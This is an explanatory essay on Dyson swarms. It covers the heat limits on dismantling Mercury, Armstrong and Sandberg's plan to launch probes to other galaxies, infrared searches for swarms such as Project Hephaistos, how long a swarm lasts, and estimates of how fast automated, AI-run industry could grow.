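dM/dt = 3σT⁴ / (Gρ)

Here ρ is the planet's density and G is the gravitational constant. At 1,000 K, the rate is 470 million tonnes per second, and dismantling takes two thirds longer than the simple estimate.

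| Surface temperature | What happens at about this temperature | Time, surface kept at full size | Time, surface shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Aluminium has melted | 13,400 years | 22,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and rock melt | 840 years | 1,400 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 years | 280 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant known solids melt | 52 years | 90 years |

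On these assumptions, Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule could not be met even with machinery made of tantalum hafnium carbide, which melts at around 4,000 K. Near the end of their plan, the heat from lifting alone would bring Mercury's surface to about 12,000 K, twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

Growth would slow well before that. With a limit of 1,000 K, the loop runs normally for about 25 years, then stalls with more than 99.99% of Mercury still in place. After that, the swarm grows by a fixed amount each year, regardless of how much spare power it has. A century later it would catch just under 0.5% of the Sun's light. That would fall short of the plan but still be about 90 billion times the power people use today.

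Bradbury (1999) argued in *Planetary Dismantlement* that everything depends on how efficiently the machines turn incoming power into useful work, and suggested beaming the power down with single-colour diode lasers. He is right that heat per kilogram is what matters, but the efficiency required is extreme. Removing nearly all of Mercury in four years with the surface at 1,000 K would require launchers that waste no more than 0.03% of the energy. Dismantling the planet in 11 days would lower that limit to about two parts in a million. Armstrong and Sandberg cite theoretical designs for electromagnetic launchers with efficiencies close to 100%, but assume 50% for launching the probes themselves.

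### Ways to lose the heat

Mercury's interior could absorb only a small part of the heat. Rock and metal absorb about 500 joules per kilogram for each degree of warming, so heating the whole planet by 1,000 degrees would store less than a tenth of its binding energy. Getting the heat inside is even harder, because it spreads through rock by only about 25 metres in a decade. The core is also already hot. Armstrong and Sandberg aren't sure how to cool it as the digging goes deeper, though they suggest that its heat might supply some power.

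A better approach is to release the heat somewhere else. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that a swarm can collect its energy in one place, use it in another and radiate the waste heat from a third. At the peak of Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, radiators at 1,000 K would need about 22,000 times Mercury's surface area. The swarm would by then be almost 200 times larger than the radiators, so there would be enough room for them in orbit. Connecting them to the ground would be harder, because the pipes or cables would have to hold themselves up against Mercury's gravity while carrying a huge flow of heat. The essay considers hanging heat exchangers from orbital rings, which are moving hoops around the planet that would support fixed platforms, but leaves open how much energy it would take to keep the rings stable.

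Scoops would avoid the connection altogether. Machines on the ground would toss material a few hundred metres up, and a heavy cup-shaped satellite skimming the surface would catch it and carry it off. By a rough estimate in the essay, about half the energy would turn into heat, in the satellite rather than on the ground. At Mercury's escape velocity, each kilogram hits the cup with 9 megajoules, roughly enough to vaporise a kilogram of iron. To warm by no more than 500 degrees, the cup needs about 36 times the mass of its catch. If each cup could cool down and return once a day, keeping up with the original schedule at its peak would require a fleet with a tenth of Mercury's mass. A fleet with a thousandth of Mercury's mass could finish in about a century. This makes scoops one of the more promising ideas for removing the entire planet, although no one has yet worked out how a cup could catch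 a load of gravel at four kilometres per second every day for a hundred years.

Several other proposals would let the planet get hot. Focusing the Sun's entire output on Mercury would heat it to about 97,000 K, at which iron atoms move fast enough to escape. Pressure from all of the Sun's light could also take about 11 years to spin the planet fast enough for its equator to reach escape velocity. Both methods need a swarm that is already nearly complete, so they can't help to build one. Another method is to blast rock into space with antimatter. The machines could leave while the surface was molten, since it cools faster when hotter, and return once it was solid. But a surface that averaged 3,000 K would still need 170 to 280 years to shed the heat.

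Asteroids are a more practical alternative. They are small, so lifting material off them takes little energy, and they have a lot of surface for their mass. By the formula above, even Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, would take only about 25 years to dismantle at 1,000 K, and machines could work on thousands of smaller ones at the same time. Sunlight in the belt is around 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so it would help to bring in power from collectors nearer the Sun. The main drawback is that the whole belt contains less than 1% of Mercury's mass, by the figure in thequantummilkman's essay. If half of that were usable, it would provide 28 grams per square metre for a full swarm at Mercury's distance. Asteroids are therefore enough only if collectors can be more than a hundred times lighter than Armstrong and Sandberg assumed.

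### Thinner collectors

If collectors can be that light, the heat problem on Mercury nearly disappears. The heat limit restricts how many kilograms can leave the planet each second, but not how much sunlight each kilogram can catch. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) follows Dyson in taking about one Jupiter mass as the standard mass of a full swarm, but notes that the heat a swarm gives off puts almost no constraint on its mass, apart from weak limits set by the pressure of light. A swarm of 10-gram collectors at Mercury's distance would be 4.5 million times lighter than Jupiter.

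In the next table, only finished collector material leaves Mercury, the surface stays at 1,000 K, and lifting produces as much heat as work, as before.

| Mass per square metre | Share of Mercury needed | Time to lift it | Power that each kilogram must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.92 kg | 50% | 11,000 years | 0.8 kW |
| 100 g | 1.3% | 280 years | 30 kW |
| 10 g | 0.13% | 28 years | 300 kW |
| 1 g | 0.013% | 3 years | 3,000 kW |

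At 10 grams, Mercury would lose the equivalent of a layer about two kilometres deep and remain a planet. The lifting times exclude the 10 to 12 years it would take to grow from a one-square-kilometre seed until heat becomes the limit, and the five years needed to process the last batch. With both included, the total is about 45 years at 10 grams and 18 at 1 gram. The heat limit therefore still allows a full swarm within decades, provided that it consists of foil.

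Each square metre of foil would have to absorb 9,000 watts, turn a third of that into electricity or a beam, aim the beam at a target up to 100 million kilometres away and shed the other 6,000 watts as heat. Shedding the heat is the easy part, since a sheet that radiates from both sides would settle at about 480 K, or roughly 200 °C. The mass limit is harder to meet because it also covers the struts, wiring, transmitter, steering and dust protection. Solar arrays on today's spacecraft deliver about 0.1 kilowatts per kilogram near Earth. Even allowing for the stronger sunlight at Mercury, the 10-gram collector would have to deliver several hundred times more power per kilogram.

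Using the foil as a plain mirror to feed a central power station would make the swarm nearly as heavy as in the original plan. Even a station that delivered an impressive 1 kilowatt per kilogram would add 3 kilograms for every square metre of mirror. Wright argues that even a Dyson sphere a few millimetres thick may be at or beyond the limit of usefulness, because carrying waste heat to the radiating surface takes material. He was considering very large, cold spheres designed for high efficiency. Heat in a thin solar cell travels only about a micrometre, so his argument counts mainly against the mirrors with central stations.

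Sunlight also exerts pressure on the collectors. On an absorbing sheet of 10 grams per square metre, this pressure cancels about 8% of the Sun's gravity, so the sheet would have to orbit slightly more slowly. At 1 gram per square metre, it cancels about three quarters, and a good mirror of that mass would be pushed away from the Sun. The lightest collectors would behave more like the hovering sails in Sandberg's FAQ than like satellites.

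Refining may be a bigger problem than any of these. Most of Mercury's iron is in its core, but the thin swarm would draw on the crust, which contains only 1% iron, 7% aluminium and 10% magnesium, according to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*. Separating a kilogram of aluminium from oxygen takes at least 31 megajoules, more than three times the energy needed to lift it. If refining on the ground also wasted a joule for every joule it used, lifting and refining together would take about 125 years, compared with 28 for lifting alone. The builders could launch raw rock and refine it in orbit, but then they would have to lift about six kilograms for every kilogram of metal. The heat limit rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a somewhat hotter surface would make up the lost time. At 1,500 K, the work would go five times faster, if the refineries could withstand the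 heat.

### A smaller swarm at Mars

Those figures for the crust come from a 2021 paper by Jack Smith, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh. He considered Mercury but chose Mars. Surface temperatures on Mercury range from −170 °C to 449 °C, and entering orbit there takes a velocity change of 12.6 kilometres per second, compared with 2.8 at Mars. The European and Japanese mission BepiColombo was planned to take seven years and nine planetary flybys to reach Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg don't discuss the trip.

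Smith's swarm would orbit Mars rather than the Sun. It would consist of 5.5 billion satellites, each a folding mirror 20 metres across with a mass of 290 kilograms, including 200 kilograms of electronics and steering. The mirrors would reflect sunlight to stations on the Martian surface, which would turn 21% of it into electricity. Transmitters on Mars would beam the power to satellites near Earth, which would relay it to Earth's surface. Factories on Mars would build the mirrors from local metals, and an electromagnetic launcher with a 10-kilometre track would accelerate them to 3.5 kilometres per second.

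The swarm is meant to match human energy use in 2019, about 18.5 trillion watts, within roughly 50 years of starting construction. Smith thought the work could begin by 2040. His efficiency figure of 0.74 to 2.77% is the share of the light hitting the mirrors that reaches Earth as electricity, although his abstract reads as if the swarm captured that share of the Sun's output. At 122 kilowatts of sunlight per satellite, the whole swarm intercepts 6.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, less than two trillionths of what the Sun emits.

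The design contains at least two errors, one that overstates its difficulty and one that understates it. Smith puts Mars 1.88 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, but the true figure is 1.52 (1.88 is the length of a Martian year in Earth years). Sunlight there is therefore about 50% stronger than he assumed, and the swarm could be a third smaller. The more serious error is the orbit. He places the satellites 55 kilometres above the ground to stay clear of dust and clouds, but spacecraft arriving at Mars slow down by dipping into air about 100 kilometres up. At 55 kilometres the air is much denser, and a 20-metre mirror would fall almost at once. A higher orbit would solve this but would mean wider beams and larger ground stations.

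Smith's 50 years also has a different origin from Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years. His swarm feeds energy back into construction, but the number of launchers limits how fast it grows. In his simulation, each launcher fires once every five seconds and the builders add one launcher a year, so the total number of satellites grows with the square of the time. Launching 5.5 billion satellites would take 42 years by this calculation, however much power the swarm produces.

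Smith is also much more pessimistic about the energy needed for construction. He allows a trillion joules for each satellite, including the energy to expand the factories, and calls the amount difficult to estimate. That is 3.4 billion joules per kilogram, about 19 times what Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply for a kilogram of finished collector. At that rate, a Martian satellite would need almost two years to produce as much energy as its construction used, while a collector at Mercury would need less than three days on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. Using Smith's energy per kilogram in their model, and ignoring the heat limit, lengthens the recalculated 36 years to about 70.

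## Launching probes to other galaxies, and what the sky shows

Armstrong and Sandberg propose using the power of a Dyson swarm to launch small probes directly at every galaxy still within reach. Most earlier writers imagined colonists traveling from star to star and gathering resources at each stop. A probe in empty space coasts, so a distant galaxy takes no more energy to reach than a near one, only more time. On arrival, each probe would build its own swarm and launch slower probes at the other stars in that galaxy.

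### A 30-gram payload and its brakes

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the payload is a 30-gram replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms. They base this mass on a comparison with living things rather than on a design. The smallest acorn has a mass of one gram, and they allow 30 times as much for a machine that has to crawl over an asteroid and extract material from rock. The data would fit easily, since three grams of DNA could store the estimated total of all the data in the human world. Their upper limit for the replicator is 500 tonnes, about the mass that Freitas's 1980 starship would land.

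A fixed launcher gives the probe its speed, so the probe needs a rocket only for stopping. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it must start with:

Δv = c tanh[(w/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the probe has to lose, c the speed of light, w the speed of the rocket's exhaust, m₀ the mass before braking and m₁ the mass after. A fusion rocket with exhaust at 8.4% of light speed, braking from 80% of light speed, must start braking with about 450,000 times its final mass. For a 30-gram replicator that comes to 13.6 tonnes, rounded up to 15. The probe is accelerated by a launcher that stays at home, because using a rocket for that too would apply the factor twice and raise the starting mass from 15 tonnes to almost 7 million.

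The same equation makes the probe's mass very sensitive to the rocket's efficiency. The fission probe has a mass of 35 tonnes if its rocket extracts 90% of the energy theoretically available from uranium. At 50%, which Armstrong and Sandberg say current reactor designs could exceed, the mass would be about 3,500 tonnes. They admit that the efficiency assumption may be the least conservative part of their plan. They also match each fuel to a speed from which it can practically brake the probe, because a fission rocket braking from 99% of light speed would need to be more massive than Jupiter.

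### Galaxies within reach

A coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, and the gaps between galaxies keep growing as space expands. Because the expansion is accelerating, each launch speed has a maximum distance the probe can reach, however long it flies. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated the number of bright galaxies within reach by solving the equations of motion numerically and multiplying the reachable volume by the average density of such galaxies.

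| Braking rocket | Launch speed, share of light speed | Launch mass | Maximum distance, as measured today | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 2 |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 2 |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | 40 |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | 40 |

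The spare probes are there because of dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain about 10 micrometres across hits with 800 kilojoules, which they compare to a grenade blast and treat as the most a probe could survive. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. On the longest trips, a probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre would meet 3.4 such grains on average, so about one probe in 31 would get through. Armstrong and Sandberg send 40 to "guarantee" an arrival, though by their own formula dust would still destroy all 40 about a quarter of the time at the greatest distances. Nearer galaxies are safer. With ten times as much dust, each of the farthest galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes.

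### Six hours of the Sun's output

The fusion case needs the most energy:

- A 15-tonne probe at 80% of light speed has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ J.
- Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies makes 1.52 billion probes, with a total of 1.37 × 10³⁰ J.
- The launcher turns half of its electricity into motion, so it needs 2.74 × 10³⁰ J.
- A full swarm turns a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ W into electricity, which gives 1.27 × 10²⁶ W.

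Dividing the last two figures gives 21,600 seconds, or six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a future president of the solar system telling everyone to turn off their virtual reality sets for six hours so that humanity can colonise the universe.

| Braking rocket | Kinetic energy and antimatter fuel, all probes | Full swarm's time, 30 g replicator | Full swarm's time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
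| Fission | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 9 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The antimatter row is in effect based on factories turning half their electricity into antimatter. At 1% efficiency, the job would take about 18 hours instead of 2.3.

The last column shows how much the launch time depends on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. A 500-tonne replicator is 17 million times heavier, and the fuel and launch energy grow in proportion, so the time rises from six hours to 11,400 years. A full swarm could launch 44-kilogram replicators in a year or 4.4-tonne ones in a century. Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there, which could cut the energy by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even the 500-tonne fusion case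 would then take between 11 and 114 years.

With the small replicator, nobody needs a full swarm. If the builders spread the six hours of output over a longer period, a much smaller swarm is enough:

| Time allowed for all fusion launches | Share of a full swarm needed | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 100% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ W |
| 1 year | 0.07% | 8.7 × 10²² W |
| 10 years | 0.007% | 8.7 × 10²¹ W |

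Mercury's heat limit therefore matters much less for launching probes than for building a complete swarm. If the planet's surface is held at 1,000 K and the collectors are as heavy as in the original plan, the swarm would reach 0.007% of full size about 31 years after the start and 0.07% after about 45. Even at the larger size, it would use less than a thousandth of Mercury.

### The launcher and the trip

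These calculations do not show whether a launcher could work. Reaching 80% of light speed along a track as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun would take an acceleration of about 40,000 times Earth's gravity. Limiting the acceleration to 1,000 times Earth's gravity would take a track about as long as the distance from the Sun to Pluto. Near the end of the shorter track, a single 15-tonne probe would gain energy at 1.4 × 10¹⁸ W, eight times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Launching all the probes within a year would take 48 launches every second.

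Armstrong and Sandberg reply that engineers have proposed many kinds of launcher, and that it would be very surprising if none worked, given so much energy and such small probes. One option is a coilgun, which pulls a projectile along with magnetic coils. Lasers or particle beams would avoid the coilgun's long barrel. But even with a perfect mirror, a laser-driven probe turns only 67% of the light's energy into motion on the way to 80% of light speed, and 42% on the way to 50%. This loss requires some extra energy but doesn't change the overall conclusion. The launcher may still be a bigger engineering project than the small swarm that powers it.

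The table understates the dust problem for the heavy probes. It assumes a cross-section of one square centimetre for every probe, and Armstrong and Sandberg explain that a probe would pack itself tightly while coasting and unfold to brake. Packed to that width, 15 tonnes of material as dense as water would make a needle 150 kilometres long. By the same dust model, a fusion probe with a cross-section of one square metre would meet about 3,000 dangerous grains on the longest trips. A heavy probe might survive harder hits than a light one. A disposable shield flying ahead could also ionize incoming particles so that a magnetic field could deflect them. Armstrong and Sandberg mention this option but leave it out of their calculation.

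The probe then has to still work after billions of years. They argue that a machine able to stay inert between stars could probably stay inert between galaxies too. That is a big extrapolation, since even crossing the whole Milky Way at half the speed of light takes only about 200,000 years. They also want the probe to repair minor damage on the way, which is hard to combine with being inert. They calculate that drag from gas and radiation would be negligible, but they don't estimate what the radiation would do to stored data. At 99% of light speed, every hydrogen nucleus in the probe's path would hit it like a particle from an accelerator, with nearly six billion electronvolts of kinetic energy.

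The fuel would also change during the trip. Their fusion rocket burns deuterium and tritium, and tritium has a half-life of 12 years. It decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium and releases slightly more energy, so a different reactor could solve the problem. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so less than a fifth would remain after two billion years. A fission probe bound for a distant galaxy would have to carry longer-lived uranium-238 or thorium and convert it into usable fuel on arrival. The conversion equipment would have to fit into the 5% of the rocket's mass that isn't fuel.

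Braking might be easier than "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes. A magnetic sail, which pushes against a galaxy's magnetic field, would save most of the fuel, but the paper leaves it out to keep the design conservative. It also suggests that probes for the most distant galaxies might need no braking rocket, because cosmic expansion would slow them down. A probe launched at 99% of light speed would slow to 1% only after the universe had expanded about 700-fold, which would take roughly 100 billion years.

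Dust inside the Milky Way, where matter is much denser than between galaxies, is the objection that affects the timetable most. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching directly from the Sun may be impossible. They propose staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy, roughly 10,000 light years away, and note that this adds little time on a cosmic scale. However, it delays the main launch from decades after the first departure to at least 10,000 years after it. It also greatly reduces the energy needed from the Sun, because only the probes that set up the staging points have to leave from here. Launching one fusion probe takes 1.8 × 10²¹ J of electricity, about three years of today's world energy supply.

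### Infrared searches for swarms

If all this is feasible, another civilization may already have done it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way by now from any of 2.6 million other galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number of galaxies rises to 388 million. The absence of any sign of such probes is known as the Fermi paradox, which motivated Armstrong and Sandberg's paper.

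Astronomers can look for the infrared waste heat of swarms, as Dyson suggested, even if no one is sending a signal. The third paper in the series *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* examined about 100,000 galaxies observed by WISE, a NASA infrared satellite. It found none in which a civilization could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 in which the share could exceed half. Dust heated by young stars can produce the same infrared glow.

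Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University, looks at individual stars. An earlier paper from the project used data on more than 100 million stars to set upper limits on how common partial swarms could be. In the most favourable case, the limit was about one star in 100,000.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within 1,000 light years for candidates. Some 320,000 had usable detections at WISE's two longest wavelengths, 12 and 22 micrometres, where a swarm should stand out. The team compared each star with 220,745 models of a star whose swarm blocks part of the light and re-emits it as heat. About 11,000 matched well. A neural network then removed stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks and inspection by eye left seven candidates, labelled A to G, all of them small, cool stars called M dwarfs.

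Follow-up work soon cast doubt on the candidates. WISE blurs everything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds into one spot (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy behind a star can look like heat from the star. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) then used networks of radio telescopes to show that the source near G is a distant galaxy with an active black hole (*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*). The infrared light was centred on the star at short wavelengths and on the galaxy at long ones. They detected no radio emission from the star.

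By 2026 the project had added three more candidates, H, I and J. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked every candidate except G against older images. It found strong evidence of background galaxies for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only candidates D and I showed no obvious sign of one.

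*Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, July 2026) presents James Webb Space Telescope images and spectra of D and E. Each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky, and these galaxies produce the extra infrared light. A swarm around either star would have appeared more than ten times too small for the telescope to separate from the star. D, like I, had passed the check of older images, so that check does not rule out a similar galaxy near I.

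Zackrisson and colleagues also explained why the 2024 study had underestimated the problem. Each star had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of having a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. The 2024 team applied this chance only to stars with detections at the long wavelengths, about 200,000 by the later paper's count, which gives two or three false candidates. But some stars had long-wavelength detections only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 false candidates. That figure is too high because other checks would have removed many of them. Nobody has yet counted the faint, very red galaxies that would pass those checks, but Zackrisson's team thinks they could explain all seven original candidates.

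### How long a swarm lasts

Even if swarms were common, most might be gone. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how quickly the collectors in an abandoned swarm would run into one another. For a thick swarm with fully random orbits, the average time before a collector is hit is roughly

t = T / (2πF)

where T is the time of one orbit and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm covers. For a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, this gives about two months. The end would come sooner, because every collision creates fragments that can destroy more collectors. Lacki estimates that this chain reaction could grind down the whole swarm in about two days.

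Neater orbits would help only until something disturbed them. The gravity of planets or a companion star can make orbits cross within some millions of years, and pressure from starlight also disturbs them. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), an account of the same work, says that Jupiter would wreck an untended swarm around the Sun within several hundred thousand years. Builders could avoid this by ejecting troublesome planets or by using self-replicating repair robots that turn wreckage into new collectors, though the robots would have to keep working for millions of years.

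None of this stops anyone from launching probes. By the same formula, the small swarm that could launch all the probes in a year would operate for about 56 years at Mercury's distance before a typical collector was hit, even with random orbits and no steering. The launches could therefore be finished before collisions broke up the swarm.

### What an empty sky can show

The searches limit the product of several unknowns: how many civilizations arise, what share of them build large swarms, and what fraction of a star's life the swarms last. If any one of these is tiny, the sky will look empty even if swarms are easy to build. Lacki considers a much sparser structure of about 340 planet-sized screens, which would last about a million years. If every Sun-like star had one at some point in its life, only about one such star in 20,000 would have one today.

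Whether a swarm can be detected depends on its size as much as its lifetime. The 2024 search looked only for swarms that block at least a tenth of their star's light. A swarm that could launch 1.5 billion fusion probes in a year would block 0.07%, nearly 150 times less, so the search would have missed it even around one of the nearest stars. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilization could spread through the universe almost unnoticed if it wanted to.

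The galaxy survey is more informative about settlers who stay. If probes filled a galaxy and kept swarms running around nearly all of its stars, one successful launch long ago would be enough to make the whole galaxy glow, and none of the 100,000 galaxies clearly does. This is evidence against such expansion being both easy and common, but it doesn't show which of the two is false. Expansion could be easy if intelligent life is so rare that nobody within range has tried it. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider whether an undiscovered limit on automation, speed or durability makes the journey impossible. To explain the empty sky on its own, such a limit would have to stop every species that ever tried. Observations could settle whether swarms are possible only by finding one, since no number of ordinary stars can rule them out.

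## How fast automated industry could grow

The later stages of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury need an industry that doubles every eight and a half months. At last year's growth rate, world energy supply would double in 41 years. Two recent bodies of work use data on existing factories and self-replicating organisms to estimate how much of that gap would close if machines did all the labour.

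An industrial explosion is a very fast expansion of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories without human workers. The name comes from Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect an industrial explosion to start after an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in what AI can do by thinking alone, and to go more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

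### From directed workers to robot factories

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI gives each of them specific advice in real time while it reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three factors:

- Better individual work gives a factor of 2. In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the average produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker.
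- Better-run firms give a factor of 3. Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
- More manual workers give another factor of 2, as people whose office jobs have gone to AI move into physical work.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds down to 10. A forum version adds that the gain could come within a few years. The estimate is probably too high, because the factors overlap. Good firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the two counts some of the same advantage twice. Doubling the number of workers also doesn't double output unless they have twice the tools.

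In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. Machines in many factories could then together make all their own parts and build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots would double with present technology.

One way to estimate how fast automated industry could grow is to compare the value factories produce each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The source note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to produce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar assume that running day and night would make up for the cost of replacing human labour, and that better management by AI would cut the time by a factor of two to four, to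 a year or less.

The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and twice as well, would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes an existing factory whose owner spreads its cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories has to double every year, the robots must pay off each factory in about one year, so the factory's share of the robot's cost rises tenfold. Builders would also have to put up factories much faster than they do now. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the costly human thinking that goes into making robots. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they put the first doublings at "a few years", which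 is not entirely consistent with this estimate.

### Learning curves and fruit flies

Products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from data on chemicals, energy, hardware and other industries that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before robots became twice as easy to make. At that point the growth rate would also double.

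If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three take nine months, and so on. The total time never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. No physical process can double infinitely many times in six years, so the result depends on what stops the acceleration.

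Davidson and Hadshar consider two possible stopping points, one of which is set by energy. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth and each drew 100 watts, like a human body, there would be enough power for 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. Extrapolating the learning curves to that number gives a doubling time of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest case. The last figure is mainly evidence that the extrapolation is unreliable.

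The other is biology, on which they base the speed of their third stage, nanotechnology. Very small machines would build a wide range of things, and small things are quicker to build. A pair of fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days under ideal conditions, and rats can double in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, which matters because the machines would have to follow complicated instructions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that doubling in days or weeks is a reasonable upper limit on speed. Davidson also discusses the case for weekly doubling with the philosopher Will MacAskill in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which calls the last stage atomically precise manufacturing.

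Fruit flies show that a complex system can copy itself within days, but not that anything can make a turbine or a computer chip that quickly.

### What an input-output table contains

Dividing the value of manufacturing capital by manufacturing output leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. Those would have to grow too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, includes them in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

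*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) relies mainly on the US government's input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other. The column for aircraft, for example, lists how many dollars' worth of aluminium, electricity and machining go into a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed tables are for 2017 and cover about 400 industries.

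In a closed economy, everything an industry makes goes to one of four uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx + c

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. Ax is the part that other industries use up, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and c is what people consume. K is the stock of buildings and equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, so an economy growing at rate g must add gKx of new capital each year.

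To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption to zero and solves for the largest growth rate, g, and the mix of industries that can sustain it. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who also designed the self-copying constructor. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.

### A two-industry example

Imagine an economy that consists only of steelworks and machine shops. Both use the same all-purpose machine, and for the moment labour is free:

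- A machine in a steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in a machine shop makes 2 new machines a year, each from 3 tonnes of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

With 100 machines, the best arrangement is 60 in steelworks and 40 in machine shops. The steelworks make 240 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the shops to build 80 machines. Ten of these replace worn-out ones, and the other 70 add to the stock. If every new machine starts work immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year.

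With only 20 machines in the shops, the economy grows more slowly. It makes 40 new machines a year and more steel than it needs, so it starts out growing at 30%.

Suppose the economy must now produce its own labour as well, because every machine needs a robot to operate it. If a robot takes a tenth as much steel and shop time as a machine, the economy has to build 1.1 machines' worth of equipment for each machine it puts to work. Because robots need so little steel and shop time compared with the machines, growth drops only slightly, to 63% a year, and the doubling time rises to 1.1 years.

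### The result for the real economy

Binder does the same calculation for the whole US table. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that replacing a worker's thinking takes about as much computing as one published estimate gives for the human brain. That estimate spans four orders of magnitude. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants staffed around the clock |
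|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing replace labour | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New buildings wait six months to come into use, and equipment one month | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

If labour were free and plants were staffed around the clock, each dollar invested in the fastest-growing mix of capital goods would produce about 85 cents of additional capital a year, after replacing what wears out. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces and because extra factories are useless without workers to staff them.

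The cost of robots and computing matters more than Binder's summary suggests. In his August article, he writes that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate. In the series, with plants staffed around the clock, the same increase lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, which is still very fast.

The present economy also could not start at this pace because, like the toy economy with too few machine shops, it has the wrong mix of industries. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and primary metals nearly 7% instead of 0.6%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to this mix while keeping consumption at or above its present level. If half of all output goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again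 2.3 years later, while machinery and metals grow much sooner.

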